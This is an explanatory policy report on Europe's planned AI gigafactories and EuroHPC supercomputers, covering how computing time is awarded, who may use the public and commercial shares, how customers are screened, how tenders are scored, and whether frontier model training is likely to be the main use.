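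This makes a gigafactory more useful than the raw comparison suggests, but it does not close the gap. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 cover only the final training run, and the model's total computing, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half its computing that year for research and training. That would be around 870,000 equivalents for developing models, at least seven times a large gigafactory's minimum full size. A European developer with the whole site to itself could train a strong model there, but it could run far fewer experiments first than OpenAI.

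A gigafactory has plenty of capacity to train models below the frontier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many runs of that size the largest site could complete in a month, and expected Fairwater Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A full-size large gigafactory could complete about five a month, or one every six days.

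## How do researchers get time on Europe's public supercomputers?

Researchers send EuroHPC a description of a project. If it passes review, they get a fixed amount of free computing time, usually for six months or a year, and report afterwards on what they did. Start-ups and other small firms can get free time at AI Factories in a similar way, but their smaller awards involve little review, and the firms can keep their results private.

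### Who gives out the time

EuroHPC awards only part of the time on each machine. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the EU's share of the time depends on its share of the costs, up to 50% for the largest supercomputers and 35% for mid-range ones. The rest goes to the countries that host and help pay for the machine, and they award it under their own rules. For example, Finland's national computing centre, CSC, offered 13.1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour), half of what it gives out in a year, in one competition for projects starting around April 2026. CSC gave priority to the projects with the highest scores.

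Most of the EU's share of computing time is also allocated through peer review. PRACE, an older supercomputing partnership, ran the process until EuroHPC took over at the end of 2022, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

### One application, step by step

A Czech university group that wants to run large simulations for a year on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, would probably apply for Regular Access, EuroHPC's standard route for large projects. In 2026, the application deadlines were 30 March and 4 September.

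The group is eligible because its university is in an EU member state. Institutions in countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes can also apply, and companies and public bodies have their own tracks. Cineca, which runs the EuroHPC supercomputer Leonardo in Italy, warns applicants in *EuroHPC Projects* that the centre hosting a machine may add its own restrictions.

The application includes a project plan. Technical experts check whether the work is feasible on the chosen machine. Scientific reviewers judge the project's excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the planned work, according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech national supercomputing centre. A committee of scientists and engineers then ranks the proposals, and EuroHPC's Governing Board approves the winners.

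A successful group gets a set number of node hours to use within one year, up to a maximum that EuroHPC sets for each machine. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, often with several chips. In return, the group must acknowledge the computing time in its publications, contribute to events where users present their work, and send a final report within three months of finishing. The 2021 regulation also requires an "open science approach" to sharing what the group has learned.

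EuroHPC JU (2025) promised in its call for Regular Access that projects would start within four months of the deadline, but its timetable gave projects that applied by 5 September 2025 a start date of 15 February 2026, more than five months later. The first round of 2026 seems to have gone faster. The board's approval of the winners appeared in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* on 27 July, just under four months after the March deadline.

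### Sizes and waiting times

Scientists can choose between five main modes. The lengths and waiting times below come mostly from IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

| Mode | Purpose | Size | Length | Usual wait | Scientific review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how well software runs | Small, fixed | 2–3 months | 2–3 weeks | No |
| Development | Writing and improving software | Small, fixed | up to 12 months | 2–3 weeks | No |
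| AI for Science | Research that uses or builds AI models | Varies by machine | 6 months | 1 month | Yes |
| Regular | Large projects | Up to a maximum for each machine | 12 months | 4 months | Yes |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects | Over 50 million core-hours | 12 months | 6 months | Yes |

A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour, so 50 million core-hours would keep about 5,700 cores busy for a year. Extreme Scale is also the way to get a very large award on JUPITER. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call* lists JUPITER among the four machines on offer in 2026.

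AI for Science is the most relevant comparison with gigafactories because its users can work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) explicitly includes large language models. Proposals go through technical and peer review, and those that pass get time in order of arrival rather than by rank. A scientist can therefore already train a language model, though probably a fairly small one, on a public machine as an ordinary research project.

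Some projects skip part of this process. Those with EU research funding get priority in AI for Science without further evaluation, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a presentation for applicants. Other experts have usually reviewed these projects for a grant, but they may not have looked closely at the computing. The Governing Board can also set special rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU. In October 2026 it endorsed giving time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU programme building a detailed digital model of the planet.

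### How companies get time at AI Factories

Suppose instead that a ten-person start-up wants to train an AI model for factory robots. It can apply to an AI Factory under the Industrial Innovation track, which has three modes:

| Mode | Size | Length | Time to approval | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small | 1–3 months | 2 working days | First come, first served |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days | First come, first served |
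| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days | Expert panel |

Playground is for newcomers who want to try out a model or learn how the system works. Start-ups send a short application, and EuroHPC checks only their eligibility and whether the work is technically feasible, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Fast Lane is for firms that have used supercomputers before. For Large Scale, start-ups must apply by one of two monthly deadlines and pass both technical and peer review, according to the call text reposted by Granted AI, a site that lists grants. Large Scale's ten working days is very fast for a peer review, since scientists wait four months for a Regular Access decision.

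In return for the free time, users must generally acknowledge the resources, contribute to events and send a report, as scientists do, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. But the 2021 regulation exempts small and medium-sized firms from the open science duty when they use the time for their own private innovation. The start-up could therefore train its robot model at public expense, keep the model secret and later sell it.

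The smaller awards are far too small for frontier training. An award of 50,000 GPU hours would keep about 23 GPUs busy for three months. H100s running at 40% utilisation would perform about 7 × 10²² FLOP in that time, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take a Large Scale award of about 7 million H100 hours, 140 times the mode's minimum. That is a lot for one firm, but it is about 7% of the EU's yearly time on JUPITER, if the EU holds its full 50% share of the machine. Whether such a run happens depends on what the review panel will approve and how much time other users need.

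EuroHPC also limits how much time each group can get. In 2025, it reserved up to 30% of its overall share for industrial AI and up to 25% for AI in science, which left at least 45% for everything else. If EuroHPC applied the industrial limit to a machine where the EU holds half the time, industrial AI could get up to 15% of that machine's total time. Companies may have received much less than the limit. The regulation requires the Governing Board to monitor actual use by country and by type of user.

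### Military, commercial and other restricted uses

Until January 2026, the regulation required the use of EuroHPC supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications". This was weaker than a ban on military work, and it had an exception for cases the EU considered essential for its security and defence. The Council of the European Union removed the civilian focus in its amendment for the gigafactories. The amendment kept research and innovation under public programmes, public-sector work and private innovation by smaller firms as the main purposes, and added start-ups and scale-ups (fast-growing young companies) to the last group.

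After the change, a military project no longer conflicts with the law's stated focus. This does not automatically open every machine to weapons research, because the board still decides the general access conditions and individual calls can be stricter than the regulation.

In 2026 the Commission also opened the European Innovation Council's grants and investments for start-ups to technology with both civilian and defence uses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. Under a rule described in EuroHPC's 2025 presentation, certain winners of the council's Accelerator awards got priority at AI Factories without further evaluation. If that rule still applies, a start-up with a dual-use product could get public computing time without a separate EuroHPC review of its project.

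Ordinary commercial use is more restricted. The 2021 regulation allows EuroHPC to sell up to 20% of the EU's time on each machine at market prices. In a presentation that year, EuroHPC JU (2021) said paying customers would not go through peer review, but their work had to be exclusively civilian. Time awarded through EuroHPC's regular access calls is free, but Cineca describes EuroHPC resources as intended solely for research and development. A firm could use this free time to develop a chatbot, but running the finished chatbot for its customers would not fit that description.

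The regulation makes an exception for "industrial-grade" supercomputers, which EuroHPC would buy with private partners, mainly for industry to use. These have had a slow start. In November 2026, EuroHPC published board decisions to cancel the tender for one, INNOVATE, and launch another tender for an industrial-grade machine.

### The American equivalent

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) also gives researchers free computing time for specific projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI contributing resources. Researchers can start with a small award to test their code and prepare a full proposal, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). This university guide recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need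 hundreds of GPUs, but even 500 H100s running for three months would provide only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the same assumptions as before. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now turning it into a lasting programme, GovExec (2026) reported. In September, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced it had received $35 million over five years to set up and run NAIRR's operations centre. No law yet establishes the programme, although a group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so earlier in the year, according to MeriTalk.

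### Why these awards look low-risk

For each Regular Access award, EuroHPC knows who leads the project, what they plan to do, which machine they will use and when their time runs out. A group that tried to train a much larger model than it had described would soon use up its computing hours. It would also have to explain the missing results in its final report or lie about them.

The scientific review is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because its published criteria cover the quality of the project and how well the group will carry it out, but not whether the results could be dangerous. The AI for Science call mentions a focus on "ethical" AI, but its three criteria are much the same. A reviewer could still object to an alarming proposal. For most projects, though, the limit on computing time seems more important, because it keeps even a badly judged award fairly small.

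The final report may arrive 15 months after a year-long award begins, too late to stop the project. It is more useful for checking whether a group did what it promised and for deciding whether to award it more computing time.

AI Factories keep the named applicants, limited awards and final reports, but they do not require scientific review for Playground and Fast Lane. That seems reasonable for such small awards. A start-up with a very large award under Large Scale access is a harder case. A panel of experts would have reviewed its proposal, but it could train a commercial model without having to publish anything about how the model works.

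A firm's size is a poor guide to the size of its AI models. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm allows up to 249 employees, with limits on turnover or assets, and an AI developer can train a large model with far fewer people.

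## Who may use a gigafactory, and on what terms?

The EU and the participating states will give out the public share of a gigafactory's computing time, largely free of charge, to users in Europe and associated countries. The consortium will sell the rest by contract to customers from a much wider set of countries, who must pass a security screening. Neither the regulation nor the main text of the tender specifications requires the operator to ask these customers what model they want to train, how large it is or what it is for.

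If the public pays about €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the commercial share will be nearly nine-tenths of a large site's computing in phase 1. The rules are most detailed for the EU's share, which is the smallest at roughly 5%.

### Who gets the EU's hours

Under Article 12b(15) of the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January, users of the EU's computing hours must live, be established or be located in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU programmes: Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility. The paragraph has no ownership test, so the French subsidiary of an American company seems to qualify.

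Three groups pay nothing:

- **Public bodies.** The regulation attaches no condition about purpose. A public university could train a model and a tax office could run a chatbot.
- **Companies of any size, for work related to EU-funded research and innovation.** This also covers holders of a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that missed out on funding.
- **Small and medium-sized firms and scale-ups, for their own private innovation.**

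A large carmaker developing a model with its own money fits none of these groups. It could still be eligible for the EU's computing hours, but the regulation does not give it those hours for free or set a price for them.

The third group could include some fairly big AI developers. The amendment does not define "scale-up", so a company with more than 249 employees, the EU's limit for medium-sized firms, might still count as one. Like a small firm at an AI Factory, it could then train a model for free and keep it secret, but with much more computing power available.

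The EU must also reserve some capacity for research and innovation projects it funds, with guaranteed availability and scheduling priority. The regulation does not specify how much capacity.

EuroHPC's Governing Board has to monitor how the EU's hours are divided among types of user and correct any significant mismatch between each type's share and its demand. If start-ups took most of the hours while universities waited, the board might have to reserve some for the universities. Somewhat oddly, the paragraph on imbalances refers back to the rule on where users are located, not to the list of groups that pay nothing. The board could therefore argue that its duty is to balance countries, though the words "types of users" suggest otherwise.

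The EU may get more computing time than it buys. Under Article 12b(10), a member state can donate some of its own time at a gigafactory, an AI Factory or another EuroHPC supercomputer to EuroHPC, which must use it mainly for research or innovation by start-ups and small firms. These voluntary donations do not count towards a state's required contribution, so governments have little financial reason to make them.

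### Free time for open models

Article 12b(11) allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC would choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. Member states could add computing time of their own.

This is the only part of Article 12b that requires users to share what they make, and EuroHPC can choose whether to apply it. It also leaves "open" rather vague. A developer might meet the condition by letting anyone download the model, but offering Europeans cheap access through a website might also be enough.

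The EU's hours would not be enough to train a frontier model in phase 1. At €2 an hour, the EU's money buys about 60 million hours on a large site's development platform over five years. If EuroHPC used them all to train a single open model, the run would take about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025, and it would leave no platform hours at that site for any other EU user. Matching hours from the states would double the FLOP total. This much computing could still produce a strong open model, but it would be optimistic to expect a frontier one.

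### What the Governing Board has to decide

The regulation settles who is eligible and who pays nothing, but not how EuroHPC should choose among eligible users. Article 12b(14) leaves the general conditions for using the EU's hours to the Governing Board, along with special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU and for projects related to security. The main questions are:

- how users apply, and whether experts review their projects;
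- how many hours one user can have;
- how much time to reserve for EU-funded research;
- which projects count as strategic or security-related, and whether they can skip the queue;
- what users must report or publish afterwards.

The main text of the tender specifications does not answer these questions. The contract between EuroHPC and each consortium may answer some of them, since it must contain detailed access conditions for EU users and a method for counting their hours.

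The board could copy the system for AI Factories or adopt a much lighter one. Article 12b does not require a scientific review, so the law leaves open whether the EU's hours at a gigafactory will come with the same checks as a research allocation.

The board's power over security projects is also broad. They could include defence work, now that the regulation has dropped its civilian focus.

### The states' hours

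Paragraphs 14 to 16 of Article 12b apply only to the EU's computing hours. The participating states pay for at least half of the public share. EuroHPC JU said in its question-and-answer note, written before the tender, that each state would manage, allocate and use its own capacity.

One government could therefore give all its hours to universities, and another could use them to run AI services for its ministries. A third could resell them, as EuroHPC's June briefing allowed. EU State aid rules would probably limit how cheaply a government could supply hours to a company. But Article 12b does not require a state to reserve time for research, correct imbalances or offer small firms free access.

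"Public" therefore describes who bought the hours and does not reliably indicate who will use them. A company that bought time from a government would be using the public share, but its project could be just as commercial as one run on time bought from the operator.

### What kind of computing the public is buying

On a research supercomputer, users typically get time on the machine itself and bring their own software. The gigafactory tender is for something closer to a commercial cloud service. In the specifications, EuroHPC JU divides the services into three layers:

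| Layer | What users get | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Direct access to the chips, storage and network, with tools for scheduling jobs | Expert teams that run their own software |
| 2. Development platform | Ready-made programming environments and tools for building, training and adapting models, possibly also for running them | Scientists, AI developers and data scientists |
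| 3. Ready-to-use AI | Models that are already installed, translation and document tools, safety filters and auditing tools | Public administrations and small firms |

The public buys layers 2 and 3, and layer 2 includes layer 1. Public buyers can choose how to split their layer 2 hours between layers 1 and 2, but they pay the layer 2 price for all of them. A research group that needs only bare chips will therefore use hours priced for a full platform.

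Ready-to-use AI (layer 3) gets 40–50% of the public hours in the first contract, depending on the size of the site. Buyers can deviate from this mix by up to 10% and change it more freely in later contracts. Most layer 3 work is inference, such as a ministry using an installed model to summarise documents. Free research allocations generally do not cover such everyday use, but the public share of a gigafactory will cover a lot of it, as well as experiments.

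This makes the public share less worrying in one respect, because a ministry that summarises documents is not training a frontier model. But it also means that the share of hours available for training is well below the full public share. If the public gets 11% of a large site in phase 1, only about 7% of the site is for layers 1 and 2.

### One undivided block for a large run

A large training run needs many chips at once, so a user with 7 million hours spread thinly over a year may not be able to carry one out, even though the total is big enough.

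The tender deals with this by promising priority. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large foundation model, the consortium is to provide the resources as a single block. Only a public buyer can request one, so a university or start-up cannot claim a block directly from the operator. The consortium then has to discuss the request promptly and reach an agreement with the buyer, but it only promises its best efforts, "to the extent possible". If a commercial customer has already booked most of the site for three months, the public user will probably have to wait.

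This fits awkwardly with the guaranteed availability and scheduling priority that the regulation gives EU-funded research. For ordinary jobs, EuroHPC can resolve the conflict by putting those projects at the front of the queue for the EU's own hours. A very large run, though, would need chip time that the operator might otherwise sell to someone else, and EuroHPC cannot simply reserve it. The contracts may have to specify whose work takes priority.

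### How the commercial share works

The operator sells the commercial share as a cloud company would, contracting with customers to provide a certain amount of computing or a service at an agreed price. The regulation and the main text of the specifications set no maximum size for these contracts and do not require a scientific purpose, a review of the project or publication of the results.

EuroHPC JU's July press release described the gigafactories as serving users in EuroHPC's participating states, while the tender specifications published the same day describe a site "open to a global user base". The specifications are probably the better guide to the commercial share, but Article 12b(17)(e) requires non-EU customers to meet the same conditions as non-EU consortium members. If the contracts apply the tender's list of eligible countries to customers, American and Japanese companies will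 qualify, because the list includes every OECD member.

EuroHPC JU stated the rule more strictly in its non-binding June briefing, saying that users could come only from "like-minded countries". It defined these by the same list, so the difference is mostly in tone.

Some European companies wanted tighter limits. In a March 2026 letter, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) and a partner organisation called for clear priority for European users. They argued that it would be inconsistent to give non-European companies access to publicly funded computing, especially the large American cloud providers whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce.

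The argument is weaker than it looks for the commercial share, because the public pays only for its own computing hours and private investors finance the rest. Still, the public's advance commitment makes that private money easier to raise, so a foreign customer would benefit indirectly from European taxpayers. In its tender, EuroHPC let foreign companies in and required bidders to plan for a broader European customer base over time.

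### Anchor customers

An operator that has just spent billions of euros needs income quickly, and the easiest way to get it is to rent much of the site to a few big companies. The tender explicitly allows a gigafactory to start with a limited number of direct customers, including specialised cloud companies and hyperscalers (the few firms that run the world's largest data centres).

A gigafactory must normally keep its core data in the EU, under the law of a member state and out of reach of foreign authorities. An anchor customer can run its own part of the site and sell services from it to its own customers, and these sovereignty conditions may not apply to those services. The anchor customer is responsible for the data in its part, while the operator must secure the building and machines against data leaks and unauthorised access.

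For example, an American cloud company could rent 20,000 of the 40,000 H100-equivalents at a large site and offer them under its own brand. A hospital that used the service might not get the legal protection from foreign access that it would expect from a "sovereign" European facility. The June briefing suggested a stricter rule, under which contractors would ensure that all data was stored and processed in the EU. It is unclear how that would apply to an anchor customer's part of the site.

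The exception does not cover screening. The specifications require supervision and screening of "final end-users" across the entire facility, including capacity that an anchor customer manages or resells, regardless of the terms of its contract.

This could be hard to carry out. Cloud companies have many customers, some of whom rent a few chips for a few hours, and may not want to reveal their identities to a competitor. The term "final end-users" is also very broad. If a company ran a popular chatbot at a gigafactory, its end-users could include millions of members of the public. EuroHPC presumably means only the people and companies that rent computing or build services with it, but the main text of the specifications does not make this distinction.

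### What operators have to check

Every bidder has to describe a "robust screening mechanism" for all access requests. The specifications tie this to two facts about a customer:

- **Who it is and where it comes from.** Companies from outside the EU have to meet the country conditions.
- **Whether the deal might threaten the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security.** If a customer from a non-EU country might raise such concerns, the site's public governance body has to approve the access agreement in advance.

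Ownership probably matters as well as the customer's address. The regulation provides for agreements with non-EU countries on access to gigafactories, and these agreements include companies that people or firms in those countries control directly or indirectly. A company with an office in Dublin and an owner outside the EU could therefore face closer scrutiny. But the rule on prior approval refers only to "entities from third countries", and the main text of the specifications does not specify whether that includes an EU subsidiary of a non-EU company.

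The operator seems to judge first whether a deal might raise concerns, which is a weak point because the operator also earns money from the deal. The public governance body can review how the screening works and suggest improvements, but it may never see an individual contract that the operator considered harmless.

The quality of a bidder's screening plan has little effect on its chances of winning. Screening is one of several elements in the criterion on service quality and security, which is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical evaluation makes up 40% of the quality score, which makes up half of the final score. The criterion therefore accounts for at most 3 of the 100 final points, and screening for only part of that. But a bidder fails if it scores below 9 out of 15 on the criterion.

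The regulation and the main text of the specifications do not require operators to ask:

- what kind of model the customer wants to train;
- how many FLOP the training run will use;
- what the finished model is for;
- whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

The screening can miss what matters most for AI safety, because EuroHPC designed it to protect the EU from foreign interference, not to assess AI models. An American insurer that wanted 50 chips to run an existing model would face closer screening than a European company that wanted half the site to train a very powerful one. The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves and places its duties for the largest ones on the developer.

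An operator may sometimes have to learn more about a customer's project. The tender requires extra security measures for sensitive work, such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure. The operator can provide them only if it knows what kind of work it is hosting, but it needs this information to protect the work, not to judge it. According to the June briefing, consortia that use American chips must also comply with any American restrictions on how the chips are used, so operators could have to ask some customers what they plan to do.

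The specifications base the approval rule for foreign customers partly on Article I.18 of the model framework contract, the standard agreement that comes with the tender. That article might also require more information than the specifications do, as might a bidder's own screening plan. The regulation and the specifications therefore omit the items listed above, but operators may still ask for them. According to EuroHPC JU's call page, its change of deadlines in November did not alter any of the published terms.

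### The three routes compared

The table compares a research allocation on a EuroHPC supercomputer with the two shares of a gigafactory. The middle column covers only the EU's part of the public share, because each state makes its own rules for the rest.

| | Research allocation | Public share (EU's part) | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A named researcher, public body or company with a specific project | A user in the EU or an associated country | A customer from the EU or an eligible non-EU country |
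| Test | Technical check, plus expert review for most large awards | Location; the Governing Board sets the other conditions | A contract and a security screening |
| Price | Usually free | Free for public bodies, EU-funded research, and private innovation by small firms and scale-ups | Whatever the customer and seller agree |
| Size limit | The hours in the award | None in the regulation, but the EU can only give out hours it has | None in the regulation or the specifications' main text |
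| Purpose | The research or development in the application | Research, innovation or public services, including running models | No required purpose |
| Reporting | A final report from the user | A yearly audit report from the site on how the EU's hours were used; the board may require more from users | No project report required by the regulation or the specifications' main text |

A 60-person company in Tallinn might, for example, want to train a language model for Europe's smaller languages. If the training run used just over 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's extra duties would apply whichever machine the company used. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 7 million H100-equivalent hours.

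To get computing time as a research allocation, the company applies to an AI Factory for Large Scale access. Its application, which a panel of experts reads, describes the model and says how much time the company wants. If the company gets a year-long award, the run will keep about 800 H100-class GPUs, or 3% of JUPITER, busy all year. That would be more than a fifth of the time available to industrial AI on JUPITER, if the EU holds half the machine's time and EuroHPC applied its 30% limit to it. The panel might well offer less. If the application succeeds, the company pays nothing and files a report at the end, but it needs to find another computer to run the finished model for its customers.

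**Through the public share**, the company, as a small firm working on its own innovation, gets the EU's hours for free if EuroHPC selects it. On the earlier assumptions, its run would take about 58% of the EU's annual platform hours at a large site in phase 1. At a medium-sized site, the EU has about 5 million platform hours a year, so the run would use almost 17 months' worth. The Governing Board would have to decide whether one company should get that much. If the company agreed to release the model, it could instead enter a competition for open models, provided EuroHPC held one and considered the project ambitious enough.

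Even if the company had the hours, it would still need a block of chips at the same time. A quarter of a large phase 1 site, which is 10,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the run in 29 days. EuroHPC would have to request the block, and the operator would try to schedule it.

**Through the commercial share**, the company signs a contract for the same 10,000 equivalents, or about 1,400 Vera Rubin chips. At €2 an hour it pays about €14 million, and probably more, because EuroHPC expects the public to get a large discount. The operator checks the company's identity and owners, which is likely to be quick because the company is Estonian and has no foreign owners. The company doesn't need to enter a competition or get a panel's approval, and it can run the finished model at the same site for as long as it pays.

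The operator will know how many chips the company rented and for how long, because it has to bill for them. It could estimate the size of the training run from that, but neither the regulation nor the main text of the specifications requires it to. If the company instead rents from a cloud company that is an anchor customer, the cloud company sends the bill, and the operator may know little more than the name it screened.

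## Will commercial frontier training be the main use?

Commercial frontier training will probably not be the main use of the gigafactories, at least in the first phase. Commercial customers will take most of a gigafactory's computing, but they are more likely to use it to run finished models, adapt existing ones and train models well below the frontier. This forecast is uncertain because EuroHPC has not chosen any sites yet and treats the bids, including any customer agreements in them, as confidential.

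The evidence is much stronger that European public money is moving towards commercial computing than that the customers will use it for frontier training.

### What the tender rewards

EuroHPC JU scores each bid in two parts. Part 1 produces a quality score, X1, out of 100:

X1 = 0.4 × technical quality + 0.2 × potential impact + 0.4 × financial feasibility

Part 2 adds a score for the site's size and services (X2) and another for the price offered to public buyers (X3):

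final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

Multiplying out the weights shows how much each criterion can add to a final score of 100:

| Criterion | Maximum points in the final score |
|---|---|
| Price for public buyers | 25 |
| Technical quality | 20 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 |
| Size of the site | 12.5 |
| Services for public users | 12.5 |
| European sovereignty and technology | 6 |
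| Effect on the European AI ecosystem | 4 |

Science appears mainly in the last row, where it shares four final points with industry, start-ups, small firms, public administrations, skills and links to the AI Factories. A bid that earns fewer than 25 of the 40 points available for this criterion fails. A perfect score is therefore worth only 1.5 final points more than the lowest passing score, and science accounts for only part of that difference.

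Scientists also benefit from some of the other criteria. A low price lets the public budget buy more hours for everyone who uses them. Half of the service points go to infrastructure and development tools, which EuroHPC considers particularly relevant to scientists. But a bidder could earn all of these points with a platform designed for companies.

A bid for a large site gets extra points for each H100-equivalent between 40,000 and 70,000 in phase 1, and between 100,000 and 200,000 in phase 2. Doubling the full size from 100,000 to 200,000 adds five points to the final score, more than a bid can earn for its effect on the AI ecosystem. Increasing a medium-sized site from 75,000 to 100,000 adds the same five points.

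Financial feasibility counts for twice as much as potential impact. Bidders must show that the site can eventually support itself commercially, and an accredited financial firm checks their plans. The business model and market strategy, where bidders present evidence of customer demand such as letters of intent or signed contracts, are worth up to five final points. A bid that scores fewer than 15 of the 25 points for financial feasibility fails.

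The entry requirements also favour commercial operators. A bidder's members must together have averaged more than €200 million a year in turnover over three years. They must also have experience of building and running data centres, and have earned at least €5 million in three years from selling AI infrastructure services to a varied group of clients. The selection criteria do not require experience of serving scientists.

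None of this favours training over inference. EuroHPC compares the bidders' machines on standard tests worth three points in the final score, split equally between training and inference. Some of the training tests do not involve building a new model. For example, one suggested test is fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta. A bidder that cared only about frontier training would gain at most 1.5 points from these tests and could lose as many on inference.

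The scoring therefore rewards large, cheap sites with secure funding and customers, and is close to neutral about what those customers run.

### Who is bidding

The Nordic-Baltic bid, AI Gigafactory Northern, is one of the few with a published list of members. Nokia would supply the network between the sites, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models, according to Stan. The other two members are the telecoms operator Telia and Skeleton, which makes energy storage systems. The group has named sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and is still looking for one in Sweden. Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) describes a plan to spread the computing across all four countries.

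That design is awkward for frontier training, which works best with as many chips as possible in one place. One site in the group must reach full gigafactory size, but the smaller sites can serve as backup, balance the workload or offer specialised computing. If only one site reaches full size, EuroHPC divides its purchases among the sites in proportion to their chips, so some of the public hours will be at the smaller ones. The design is much less of a problem for inference, because separate sites can handle separate requests.

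Portugal's bid centres on Sines, on the Atlantic coast. Banco Português de Fomento, the state development bank, is steering it, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time and a matching sum from EuroHPC, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Those sums correspond to the first phase of a large site. The article lists Sines's cables, deep-water port and power supply as advantages, and reports that German investors are worried about bureaucracy. Sines has already attracted an American anchor customer, Microsoft, which uses a data centre there through Nscale.

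When the tender opened, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, as German contenders. The construction company Hochtief put together another consortium, but Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left it, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026). The news came out on 4 December, the day after the deadline for large sites. Losing a cloud company could hurt a bid led by a builder, since the consortium has to prove that it can sell AI computing as well as house it, though other members may be able to make up for the loss.

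The companies named in these bids mostly build networks, run cloud services or construct buildings. None of them mainly develops frontier models. A frontier model developer could still become a customer, and one may already have signed a letter of intent that EuroHPC will not publish.

### Would European developers fill the sites?

In a September 2025 speech quoted by Open Future, von der Leyen said gigafactories would help European start-ups "develop, train, and deploy their next-generation AI models". She also called the private sector's response to the plan overwhelming.

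The Commission's main answer to doubts about demand is the 76 expressions of interest it received after inviting organisations to build gigafactories. These show that many organisations wanted to own or host a site with public support, but they don't show that organisations would rent one at full price.

A single training run can use a small share of a gigafactory's capacity. Mistral, a French company and probably Europe's best-known model developer, trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 is an H100 with better memory, so the run would have occupied less than a tenth of a large gigafactory's first phase. Three companies with continuous runs of this size would leave more than 70% of the site free, although Mistral's later models may need much more computing, and developers also use computing for experiments.

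Mistral has also been building its own computing capacity. In June 2025 it announced a cloud service near Paris that would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Under the tender's index, these would count as more than 60,000 H100-equivalents, well above the minimum for the first phase of a large gigafactory. A company with that much capacity might rent more for an occasional large run, but it would be a less reliable customer than a company with no capacity of its own.

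At €2 per H100-equivalent hour, renting all 40,000 equivalents at a large site for 90 days would cost about €170 million. A well-funded European developer might pay that for an important model. Renting the site's entire commercial share for a year would cost about €620 million, and the operator has to find customers for the whole year.

The EU has a separate scheme for developers that want to build a large open model. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a competition for a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, and the prize includes time on EuroHPC's existing supercomputers. The required size sounds enormous, but a rough calculation shows that it does not call for a gigafactory:

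FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

If the model used all 400 billion parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. JUPITER could finish it in about 43 days using all its chips, and a large gigafactory in phase 1 could finish it in 26 days. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If the winner's model used a tenth, JUPITER would need just over four days.

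The competition is therefore evidence that the EU wants to pay for large-model training, but not that such training needs a gigafactory. A faster machine would mostly help a developer finish sooner, run more experiments or use more data.

### Industrial demand and inference

Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich provides some of the best evidence of what European companies will pay for. It opened in February 2026 and its first stage is already fully booked, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Customers, including Siemens and Daimler Trucks, use the site to train language models, develop robots and simulate production lines.

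Telekom is now spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts. EuroHPC expects a medium-sized gigafactory to need 15–30 megawatts in phase 1, although the Munich chips may do less computing per watt than those in a newer gigafactory. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the project as an investment made without state money.

So there is demand in Europe, at roughly the scale of a small gigafactory, from companies that do not sell AI models. Some of these customers train language models, but neither their industry nor the size of the site suggests frontier training. A truck maker has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of euros on a general-purpose model when it can adapt an existing one to its own documents and machines. Its robots and software then need inference for as long as they are in use.

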